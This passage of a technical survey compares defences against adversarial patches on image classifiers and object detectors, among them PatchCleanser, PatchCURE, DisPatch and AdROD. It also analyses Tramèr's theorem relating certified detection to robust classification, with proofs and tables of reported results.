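| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
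| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training with whole-image noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Every defence that tries to remove or suppress the pattern failed badly against the clothes. Training with only faint noise did much better, even though it wasn't designed for patches or clothes.

The noise is also essential to PBCAT. When Li and colleagues trained on plain square patches without it, AP against the cardboard patch was 35.4, no better than with no defence. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8, and selecting tiles by their effect raised it to 77.6. Larger training patches made the results worse. Li's team suspects that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the model to learn anything, whereas faint noise can cover the whole object and still leave it recognisable.

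The gains vary between object detectors. With PBCAT, FCOS reached only 26.0 against AdvCaT, and the transformer-based DN-DETR only 16.8 against AdvTexture. The tests with clothes used rendered images. The designers of the two clothing attacks also supplied four videos for a physical test, and the PBCAT model found the wearer in most frames. Those clothes were presumably not optimised against PBCAT, which matters a great deal because in the printed-clothes study described earlier, an adversarially trained model did well only until the clothes were optimised against it.

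### Masking twice

A masking detector raises an alarm when the mutants disagree. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use a second round of masks to work out which label is right. With a set of 36 masks, the algorithm is:

1. Apply each mask to the image in turn. If all 36 mutants get the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, find the majority label. Take each mutant with a different label and apply every mask to it again. If its label never changes, return that label.
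3. If no minority label survives this test, return the majority label.

In the earlier stop sign example, only the mutant that hides the sticker is labelled "stop". PatchCleanser then covers further parts of that mutant. The sticker is already hidden, so the label should remain "stop", and the algorithm returns it.

The guarantee depends on a condition called two-mask correctness. A clean image $x$ with true label $y$ meets it if

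$$f\big((1-M)\odot(1-N)\odot x\big)=y\quad\text{for all } M,N\in\mathbb{M}$$

**Claim.** If a clean image has two-mask correctness, PatchCleanser returns $y$ for every version with a patch that one mask can cover.

**Proof.** Let $M^*$ be the mask that covers the patch. Each step of the algorithm can return a label, so there are three cases.

- Step 1 returns a label only if all mutants agree. The mutant made with $M^*$ gets $y$, so the label they agree on is $y$.
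- Step 2 cannot return a wrong label. Take a mutant with a wrong label. One of the second masks is $M^*$, which removes the patch and leaves a clean image with two masks on it. That image gets $y$, so the label changes and the mutant fails the test.
- Step 3 applies only if no minority label survived. If $y$ had been a minority label, the mutant made with $M^*$ would have survived, because every second mask leaves its label at $y$. So $y$ must be the majority label. ∎

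A set of 36 masks contains $36\times 35/2=630$ pairs of different masks. The condition also covers $M=N$, which adds the 36 single masks, so a certificate for classification requires 666 predictions. A certificate for detection requires only the 36 single-mask predictions.

This difference does not slow down the running system, because the defender computes certificates in advance. For each image, PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions if the mutants agree, and up to 35 more for each mutant in the minority. A masking detector needs 37, including one for the unmasked input. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times the 16.7 milliseconds of the undefended model, which suggests that the second round is seldom long on clean images, though attacked images can take longer. They also describe a variant that tests masks with different labels against each other in pairs.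 It needs about 70 predictions at most and has the same certificates, but labels slightly fewer clean images correctly.

The second round also helps on unattacked images. A masking detector would raise a false alarm over one odd label, but PatchCleanser can still reject that label and return the majority one. On ImageNet, it labelled 83.9% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model.

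### Certified recovery against certified detection

With the same model and masks, every image with two-mask correctness also meets the one-mask condition for detection. Basic masking therefore certifies at least as many images for detection as PatchCleanser certifies for recovery. The difference depends on how often the model can recognise an object with one mask applied but not with two.

Xiang and colleagues rebuilt Minority Reports, the first certified masking detector, with the same vision transformer and masks as PatchCleanser. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images for detection, while PatchCleanser certified 62.1% for recovery. But Minority Reports certified only about 60% at the setting where it labeled about as many clean images correctly as PatchCleanser did.

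A second comparison uses a masked autoencoder as the base model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested PatchCleanser with one in *PatchCURE*, and Zhou and colleagues tested basic masking with one. The patch again covers 2% of the image.

| Base model | Guarantee | Clean images labelled correctly without an alarm | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Recovery (PatchCleanser) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
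| Vision transformer | Detection (Minority Reports) | about 84% | about 60% |
| Masked autoencoder | Recovery (PatchCleanser) | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | Detection (basic masking) | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The last two rows come from separate papers whose undefended models differed by about one percentage point, so the gap between the rows is approximate. Taken at face value, detection protects 693 of 1,000 images from a silent error, while recovery guarantees the right label on 611. Without an attack, recovery labels 825 correctly, while detection labels 693 correctly and raises an alarm on most of the rest. Detection therefore certifies 82 more images than recovery, but with a weaker guarantee, and correctly labels 132 fewer clean images.

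The advantage of detection grows with the size of the patch. Against patches 112 pixels wide, PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of images, while basic masking certified roughly 47% in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The base models differ here, but they gave similar recovery results at the smaller patch size, so they probably explain little of the gap. Mask size is a better explanation. With 36 masks, a 32-pixel patch requires masks 64 pixels wide, and two of them hide at most 16% of the image. A 112-pixel patch requires masks 130 pixels wide, so one hides a third of the image and two in opposite corners hide 65%.

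Recovery also has more trouble with patches other than a single square. PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of 500 images against one square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares. With two patches, the certificate has to hold for up to four masks at once, and 36 masks can form 58,905 groups of four.

These certificates are lower limits on accuracy under attack. When Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, trying ten patch positions on each, the undefended model classified none of them correctly. PatchCleanser classified 69.9% correctly, compared with a certified 63.6% on the same images. The attack targeted the undefended model, so a better attack could probably close some of that gap.

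### Faster certificates and more objects

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network for every mask. PatchCURE splits the network in two. The first part runs only once, and each of its features depends on a small part of the image. The masks cover these features instead of pixels, so only the second part has to run many times. In one version, each feature depends on a vertical strip 16 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most three of the 14 strips.

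The fastest version handled 189.9 images per second, almost as many as an undefended vision transformer (191.7) and about 90 times as many as PatchCleanser (2.1). It labelled 78.3% of clean images correctly and certified 44.2%, down from 82.5% and 61.1%. Moving the split towards the input makes the defence slower but raises both percentages.

PatchCURE's advantage over PatchCleanser is at high speeds, which PatchCleanser cannot reach. At lower speeds, a faster setting of PatchCleanser certified 55.1% of images at 12.5 images per second, while one version of PatchCURE certified 53.8% at 8.3 images per second. These figures come from a table by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, and are an exception to their conclusion that PatchCURE is the most robust option at every speed.

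A street scene contains many objects, so a single label is not enough. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) splits the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a person or a bicycle, and protects each answer with PatchCleanser. It also uses the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide only the dog and the bicycle, and a patch near the top could hide only the people. None of the three answers is safe individually, but at least one must survive because no single patch can hide all three.

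On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, the defence lowered AP on clean images from 91.1 to 85.3. AP here measures whether the model names the right objects, not whether it locates them. The certified AP was 41.8, or 44.9 with the argument about location. Both are far below the clean score, partly because many objects in these scenes are small enough for a mask to hide completely. The guarantee could still be useful against hiding attacks, since it can establish that "person" stays on the list, though not where the person is.

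ObjectSeeker does return boxes. A person hidden from the detector by a patch can be detected in the masked copies that cover the patch, and the method does not need to know the patch's size or shape. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that ObjectSeeker lowered AP on clean images only from 56.2 to 55.7 but took 96.6 times as long as the undefended model. Its guarantee is for one patch. When *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) put a patch on every person in the image, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 51.0 without a defence and 18.4 with ObjectSeeker.

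### Regenerating the image or randomising the model

Some recent methods neither train on attacks nor provide provable guarantees. Concept-based masking (2025) suppresses the internal concepts that most influence a classifier's prediction, without first detecting a patch. As with earlier methods, the difficulty is that the real object also influences the prediction.

DisPatch redraws the entire image with a diffusion model. It covers alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in from their surroundings, and then does the same for the other squares. The new image contains no original pixels, but it may distort real objects. DisPatch therefore compares it with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces only the group that changed more. This means it locates suspicious regions, although Ma and colleagues contrast it with methods that "detect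 and remove" patches.

Against hiding attacks on three object detectors, DisPatch raised the average AP from 68.6 to 89.3. PAD, the next best defence, reached 87.2 but needed more than a minute per image, compared with about a third of a second for DisPatch. Ma and colleagues also printed the cardboard patch and filmed it indoors, where DisPatch cut the attack success rate against YOLOv3 from 99% to 20%.

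The patches in these tests did not target the defence. Ma and colleagues report that DisPatch also resists adaptive attacks, but the checkerboard has a possible weakness. Its squares are 16 pixels wide in an image of 512 by 512, so a larger patch is always partly visible when the diffusion model fills in the rest. An attacker could look for a pattern that the model can accurately reconstruct from the visible parts, so the comparison would show little difference. DisPatch would also work poorly as an alarm without changes, because it sorts the pixels into two groups and so marks part of every image as suspicious.

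AdROD protects an object detector by changing it for every video frame. A small network turns random numbers into ten sets of adjustments to the detector's weights, producing ten models. Each model receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks. The attacker may know everything except the random numbers, so they have to design a patch without knowing the exact models it must fool.

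Against one attack on stop signs, random weights alone lowered the ASR from 72.8% to 61.3%, shuffling alone lowered it to 49.8%, and the two together lowered it to 19.5%. Accepting every object that any of the ten models detected also added many false detections, which lowered AP on clean images from 56.2 to 42.4. Wu and colleagues raised it back to 54.1 by keeping uncertain objects only where the models' outputs differed most. A patch tends to fool only some of the models, while all of them produce similar outputs for ordinary false detections. This is another consistency check, but the system uses it to restore the missing object instead of raising an alarm.

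Running ten models takes 13 times as long as running one. A faster mode runs only the original object detector and a tracker, and starts the other models when an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames. If those models cannot find the object either, the system issues a warning. This mode takes 1.03 times as long as the undefended model when nothing is wrong, and about five times as long on average under attack. In an outdoor test, the attack success rate against it was 5.8%. But the tracker must have seen the object at least once, so a patch that hides a stop sign from the first frame onwards never triggers the extra models.

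As with other randomised defences, an attacker who does not know the random numbers can still generate thousands of such models and optimise a patch to fool most of them. AdROD makes this harder and requires the attacker to use more computation, but it offers no proof that such a patch does not exist.

### When a label is necessary

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal argue that an alarm is of limited use when no person can take over, as in a driverless car. The car has to identify a stop sign, so a defence that usually recovers the label is more useful than one that often returns no label. The same applies to a camera that has to find pedestrians, because an alarm about a patch does not show where the hidden person is.

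An alarm is enough at a staffed checkpoint, or when someone reviews the footage later. In both cases, certified detection is the better choice if attackers may use large patches and the staff can handle the false alarms. Neither kind of certificate helps against clothes that cover most of the body. Adversarial training has the best results in adaptive tests, but it gives no warning when it fails.

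For small patches, a system can both warn of an attack and classify the image. PatchCleanser's first round already produces the disagreement that would trigger a masking detector, so the same 36 predictions can provide a warning and serve as the first step in choosing a label. The warning would still go off on many clean images, but each time the system would also have a label to use.

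## Is detecting an attack as hard as classifying through it?

Against small patches, certified detection covered only about eight percentage points more ImageNet images than certified recovery, although detection looks much easier. Tramèr proved an exact limit on this advantage for a different attacker, who may change the whole image but only up to a distance $\varepsilon$. Anyone with a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can turn it into a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, provided there is no limit on the time the classifier takes per image.

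### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem holds for any distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality, $d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c)$, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let $g$ be the detector. Given an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier $f$ works as follows:

1. Run $g$ on $\hat x$. If $g$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $g$ raises an alarm, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return the label $g$ gives to that image.
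3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

**Claim.** If $g$ is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, then $f$ gives the correct label $y$ to every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

**Proof.** Let the attacker choose any $\hat x$ with $d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon/2$.

- Suppose $g$ gives $\hat x$ a label. Since $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $g$ is robust there, the label must be $y$.
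- Suppose $g$ raises an alarm. The search cannot come back empty, because the clean image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and $g$ accepts $x$. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$$

so $g$ must give $x'$ either $y$ or an alarm. It accepted $x'$, so the label is $y$. ∎

The classifier doesn't need to identify the clean image, because every accepted image it could find has the right label. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, since it outputs the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

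The search makes the classifier impractical to run. For a detector that is robust at $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the search covers changes of up to 4 steps in either direction for each of an image's 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. That leaves 9 options per value and about $10^{2931}$ images in total. A search that follows gradients is far quicker, but it may miss the images that the detector accepts. Tramèr therefore describes the classifier as explicit but inefficient, since he specifies it in full but nobody can run it reliably.

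Even if the search is unreliable, trying to build the classifier is still a way to test the detector. Suppose a defender alters a clean test image by up to $\varepsilon/2$ so that the detector raises an alarm, then searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image for one the detector accepts. If the search finds an image with the wrong label, that image is an attack within $\varepsilon$ of the original that evades the detector.

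### The same result in error-correcting codes

Engineers who send messages over noisy lines have long known a version of this. In a repetition code of length three, the sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The distance between two words is the number of positions where they differ.

If noise flips one or two digits of 000, the receiver gets a word such as 001 or 011. Only 000 and 111 are valid, so the receiver can detect the error. The code can detect up to two flips but not three, because three flips turn 000 into 111, which is also valid.

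To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearer of the two proper words, 000 and 111. That turns 001 back into 000, but it turns 011 into 111, which is wrong if the sender meant 000, so the code can correct only one error.

Tramèr's classifier follows the same procedure. A clean image corresponds to a proper word, the attack to the noise, and the alarm to receiving an improper word. With $\varepsilon=2$, the input 001 triggers an alarm, so the classifier searches within distance 1 and finds 000.

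In both cases, if a detector is robust on two clean images with different labels, the images must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise, an attacker could turn one into the other and the detector would accept it. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the two images therefore do not overlap, so an input inside one of them can have come from only one of the two images.

### From a classifier to a detector, and the price

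A robust classifier can also be turned into a detector. Given a classifier $f$ that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, the detector applies $f$ to every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of its input. If all of them get the same label, it returns that label, and otherwise it raises an alarm. This is much like basic masking, but with small changes to the image instead of masks.

**Claim.** If $f$ is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$, the new detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$.

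**Proof.** On the clean image, every neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$ gets the label $y$, so the detector returns $y$. Now let the attacker move to some $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and let $m$ be the point halfway between them. Since $m$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, we have $f(m)=y$. But $m$ is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, so the detector examines it. If $f(\hat x)\ne y$, the two labels differ and the detector raises an alarm. If $f(\hat x)=y$, the detector returns either $y$ or an alarm. ∎

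Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Under the usual image distances, averaging the two images pixel by pixel gives such a point. The construction fails for some other distances. For example, if any two different images count as exactly 1 apart, no image lies halfway between them.

The detector's robustness also lowers its accuracy on clean images. It returns the right label for a clean image only if the classifier is right about that image and all its neighbours, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best results on RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attacks of up to $8/255$. By the theorem, it yields a detector that is robust at $16/255$ on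 75.28% of images. But the detector would raise a false alarm on the 18.3% of images that the classifier labels correctly when clean but not under attack, which is about one in five of the clean images it labels correctly.

A certified classifier can be turned into a fast detector that raises an alarm whenever the classifier cannot certify its label. Certification sometimes fails on safe images, which adds false alarms.

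Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tried a rougher version on a small CIFAR-10 network. They used an ordinary gradient attack to search within $\varepsilon/4$ of the input, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, for an image that the network labelled differently, and rejected the input if they found one. Their main results give 44.8% robust accuracy for adversarial training alone and 63.4% with rejection. Another table, which compares attacks on an adversarially trained model with rejection, gives only 45.8%. Rejection therefore added either about 19 points or one, and the lower figure deserves more weight because testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness.

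### Using the theorem to check published claims

Tramèr compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at $4/255$, and the other is a detector, which may reject inputs, with 90% robust accuracy at $8/255$. Anyone who knew the field in 2022 would have doubted the classifier, because the best known result at $4/255$ was about 79%. The detector would have been harder to judge, because detectors had no established record to compare it with. But the theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent apart from running time.

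He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers reported only a false alarm rate and a miss rate, which he converted with

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{clean error}+\text{false alarm rate}+\text{miss rate})$$

The sum may count one image several times, so the real claims could be even stronger.

One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at $\varepsilon=2.9$ in $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If that figure is correct, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, $2.9/2=1.45$. The best classifier at the time reached 30% at 1.45. Either the detector's designers had more than doubled the best result in robust classification, or the detector was weaker than their tests suggested.

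Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known one. Tramèr mainly attributes this to most of their designers having tested only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors. Comparing the implied classifiers with the best known one could have raised suspicion about the detectors without anyone having to design an attack.

The theorem also applies to a detector whose designers did try an adaptive attack. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) compares an input's activity at each layer of the network with that of the most similar clean examples. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a clean error of 5%, a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 4. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with $1-0.44=56\%$ robust accuracy at distance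 2, where the best classifier had 10%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack could change an image by up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap in a real picture of another digit. A claim of 74% robust accuracy therefore cannot be right, even without the theorem.

The count of 12 out of 14 needs qualification. Three of the twelve exceeded the best classifier by seven points or fewer, which is a modest improvement. Tramèr chose the detectors partly because their figures were easy to convert, so they are not a random sample. He also treated results against fixed attacks as claims about all attacks. His argument therefore does not apply to a designer who claimed only to catch certain known attacks, although such a detector offers little protection.

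The robustness claimed for the two detectors that passed was lower than what the best classifiers had already achieved at half the distance, so passing is not evidence that a detector is robust.

The theorem also carries some limits on classifiers over to detectors. If no classifier can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$, then no detector can combine them at $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's text has $\varepsilon/2$ for the detector, but the theorem supports only $2\varepsilon$.)

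### Do newer classifiers change the verdict?

The check becomes more lenient as classifiers improve, because the performance claimed for a detector must then be higher before it implies a breakthrough. As of July 2026, these were the leading models in Bunzel's comparison. Ordinary models are those not hardened against attacks.

| Images and attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
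|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of tiny photographs, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. The newest model in the ranking is from 2024, so the ranking doesn't include any progress made in the following two years.

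The ranking and Tramèr's survey use different distances, but a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes. The best robust accuracy at $8/255$ is therefore also an upper limit at $10/255$ or $13/255$, which is enough to recheck four of the claims.

| Images and distance | Robust accuracy the detector implies | Best classifier in Tramèr's survey | Upper limit from the 2026 figures |
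|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.85 | 90% | 66% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 10/255 | 81% | 59% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 13/255 | 80% | 44% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 5/255 | 76% | 30% | 62.1% |

All four claims would still be breakthroughs, and the real gaps are wider than the table suggests, because the limits come from easier tests.

The claim of 75% at 1.45 is harder to settle, but it probably still goes well beyond any existing classifier. The only available limit, the new classifier's 87.3% at distance 0.5, doesn't rule out 75%. But the earlier classifier lost 36 points between 0.85 and 1.45, falling from 66% to 30%. To match the claim, the new one would have to lose only about 12 points over the longer stretch from 0.5 to 1.45.

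One detector in the survey probably no longer implies a classifier better than the best available. It implied an ImageNet classifier with 68% accuracy at $1/255$, which looked impressive when the best had 55%. The leading model now has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% at $4/255$. If its accuracy falls evenly in between, it has about 75% at $1/255$. Newer classifiers may well have closed the smallest gaps in the survey too, but most of the large ones remain.

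### Certified results

Comparing certified defenses does not depend on how strong anyone's attack was. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier's distance | Certified classification | Detector's distance | Certified detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The theorem shows that the classifier in each row can be converted into a slow detector that covers the same percentage of images at twice the distance. The real detector is fast, and its percentage is within two points of the slow detector's. At the same distance of $8/255$, certified detection covers 37% of images and certified classification covers 33%.

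The match is striking, but it covers only two systems and two distances. Tramèr puts less weight on it than on the survey. Unlimited computing time makes certification easy in principle, because a program could check every image within the distance one by one. A slow certified classifier with a record score would therefore not be surprising, so a certified detector would not be suspicious for implying that one exists.

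### Is data or computing time the limit?

The same worry applies to the whole survey. If slow classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones, the theorem is still true but less useful as a check. A detector's figures could be correct even if they imply an excellent slow classifier, and detection would be easier than classification for anyone who needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

Tramèr doubts this because he thinks robust classifiers lack data more than computing time. He cites a proof that in one simple artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computing power it uses. He also notes that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the model fails on attacked images outside the training set. This suggests that it had too few training images. If computing power were the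 obstacle, the model should fail on those images too.

The slow classifier in the theorem uses no new data, only an existing detector and more computation for each image. If a lack of data is what limits robustness, the extra computation should not help much, so a huge gain in robustness would be as surprising in the slow classifier as in a fast one.

Since then, researchers have partly blurred the line between data and computing by generating training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 74% at $8/255$, three points above the previous record. They modelled the classifier's loss on test images, which combines its errors on clean and attacked versions, as

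$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to their experiments, some of which depend on the quality of the images. With good synthetic images, the most efficient plan was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate, so neither was the only bottleneck. The term $E$ is what remains however large both become.

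The study's fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. In a small test, people also scored about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images had changed so much that the original label no longer fit. Reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. More computing power improves robustness in this study, but slowly, and all of it is used during training, whereas the slow classifier in the theorem can compute only after training is over.

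#### Extra computing when the image arrives

Defences that do extra computation on each image are a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them, which took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the models they protected. Five of those models were already robust. The defences lowered the robust accuracy of four of the five and left the other unchanged at 66.6%. One defence took 407 times as long and lowered robust accuracy from 59.4% to 58.4%. The remaining four models had little or no robustness on their own, and the largest gain among them was from 0% to 33.7%, well below what an ordinary hardened classifier achieves.

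These results give Tramèr only limited support. Running 500 times as long still takes far less computation than the search in the theorem, and another design could still work even though nine have failed.

More recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, supports slow computation somewhat more. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, start from an earlier result in which attacked images fooled one of OpenAI's reasoning models 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time when it reasoned for as long as the test allowed. In their own experiments, longer reasoning helped a model with an ordinary image encoder only a little, but helped significantly once they hardened the encoder against attacks. Longer reasoning seems to amplify robustness that training has already provided, which fits the view that the shortage is in training.

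#### What theory allows

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, also proved that computing after the input arrives can help. They constructed a task from cryptographic parts in which a defender who does so can beat every defender who publishes a fixed model. The task is generative, meaning that one input has many valid outputs, and their proof does not settle whether any classification task behaves this way. In an earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found that defence by detection and defence by mitigation are equivalent for classification, but not for some generative tasks.

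The attacker's computing time matters as well. Tramèr's definition of robustness covers every image within the distance, including ones that no real attacker could find. A detector with a few blind spots that would take centuries to find would be safe in practice but not robust by this definition. The slow classifier, whose search has no time limit, might reach one of those blind spots and return the wrong label. Gluch and colleagues note that other researchers have used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist every attacker with realistic computing power but not one with unlimited power. Nobody has shown that a detector for ordinary photographs gains anything from limits on the attacker's computing power, and attackers have rarely needed long to find the blind spots.

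### What the factor of two leaves to detection

Halving the distance can raise robust accuracy considerably. In 2022, the best classifier on CIFAR-10 had about 79% robust accuracy at $4/255$. Someone could therefore claim up to 79% for a detector at $8/255$ without implying a more robust classifier than already existed. The best classifier at $8/255$ had 66.6%, according to Palumbo and colleagues, so a detector could add about 12 points. The 79% figure is only the best result measured at half the distance and rises whenever someone builds a better classifier, though they call it a theoretical upper bound.

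For larger changes, accuracy falls more steeply and being able to raise an alarm is more useful. The best classifier in Tramèr's survey had 30% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.45 and 10% at 2, so its accuracy at 1.7 was between those figures. At half that distance, 0.85, it had 66%. A detector could have reached 66% at 1.7, more than twice the classifier's accuracy there, without contradicting anything known about classifiers.

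The construction that guarantees this gain would also cut clean accuracy to 66%, but the theorem does not imply that every detector must lose that much. A cleverly designed detector might keep most of its clean accuracy and run fast enough to use. These are the two properties that researchers can still hope to improve in detectors without a breakthrough in classification.

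## Does the equivalence hold for patches, and are there ways around it?

Tramèr's theorem needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr points out that the usual measure of patch size, the number of pixels in one connected block, does not. Suppose an attacker changes a 32 by 32 square in the top left corner of a 224 by 224 image, then another in the bottom right corner. Each step changes 1,024 pixels, so under the triangle inequality the distance between the original and final images could be at most 2,048. But the smallest square that contains both changes is the whole image, which has 50,176 pixels, about 25 times that limit.

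The number of changed pixels, wherever they lie, is a proper distance, but using it means assuming an attacker who can scatter 1,024 changes across the image. A detector that catches every square patch may fail against that attacker, so we would learn little about patches from the theorem.

Tramèr left the case of patches open. The derivation in the next four parts is original. It builds on his two theorems, and nobody has reviewed it.

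### A distance that counts patches

Fix the set $\mathcal{R}$ of regions a patch may occupy, such as all 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel square. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of these regions that together contain every pixel where the images differ:

$$d(x,x')=\min\big\{k:\ x=x'\ \text{outside}\ R_1\cup\dots\cup R_k\ \text{for some}\ R_1,\dots,R_k\in\mathcal{R}\big\}$$

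Identical images are at distance 0, and an image with one patch is at distance 1 from the original. A stop sign with four small stickers placed far apart is at distance 4 from the clean sign.

This distance obeys the triangle inequality. If a pixel differs between images $a$ and $c$, it must differ between $a$ and $b$ or between $b$ and $c$. So the regions covering the changes from $a$ to $b$ and those covering the changes from $b$ to $c$ together cover all the changes from $a$ to $c$.

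Turning a classifier into a detector also requires a halfway point. If $x$ and $\hat x$ differ only in the regions $R_1$ and $R_2$, copying the pixels of $\hat x$ inside $R_1$ into $x$ gives such a point, $m$, which is one patch away from $x$ and at most one patch from $\hat x$.

Both of Tramèr's theorems therefore apply. If a detector is robust against any two patches on a certain share of images, then a classifier exists that is robust against any one patch on at least that share. Conversely, a classifier robust against one patch can be turned into a detector robust against two. The resulting classifier and detector would be far too slow to run, since roughly $10^{7400}$ images lie within one 32-pixel patch of any given image.

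The theorem isn't useful for a detector that catches only one patch, because it would yield a classifier robust against half a patch, and no two different images are half a patch apart.

A simple case shows that detecting one patch is easier than classifying through one. Suppose the patch can cover either the left half or the right half of the image, and the input shows the left half of a stop sign joined to the right half of a speed limit sign. An attacker could have made this image from either sign, so no classifier can give the right answer in both cases. But a detector can label both clean signs correctly and raise an alarm on the mixture.

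### Two masks give both guarantees

The slow search is unnecessary for defences that use masks. PatchCleanser requires the model to label a clean image correctly under every pair of masks. This condition, called two-mask correctness, also certifies a detector against two patches. The detector makes one masked copy of the image for each pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If all the copies get the same label, the detector returns that label. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

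**Claim.** If a clean image $x$ with true label $y$ has two-mask correctness, this detector returns $y$ on $x$ and returns either $y$ or ⊥ on every version of $x$ with two patches.

**Proof.** On the clean image, every mutant gets $y$, so the detector returns $y$. Now let $x'$ be a version with two patches, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be masks that cover them. Applying both masks removes everything the attacker did:

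$$(1-M_1)\odot(1-M_2)\odot x'=(1-M_1)\odot(1-M_2)\odot x$$

This mutant therefore gets $y$. If all the mutants agree, they agree on $y$, and if they do not, the detector raises an alarm. ∎

With 36 masks, the 666 predictions that certify recovery from one patch also certify detection of two. The 62.1% of ImageNet images that PatchCleanser certified for recovery are therefore also certified for detection of two patches, each covering 2% of the image.

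However, PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of clean images correctly. The two-patch detector gives the correct label only when the model labels every mutant correctly, which again happens for 62.1% of clean images. With the same model and masks, PatchCleanser is the better choice unless the defender expects a second patch.

Tramèr thought that an efficient conversion between detection and classification was implausible, at least with his method, which searches for an image the detector accepts. Masking avoids this search by hiding the patch instead of trying everything the patch could contain. This is consistent with his view because it works only for defences built from masks.

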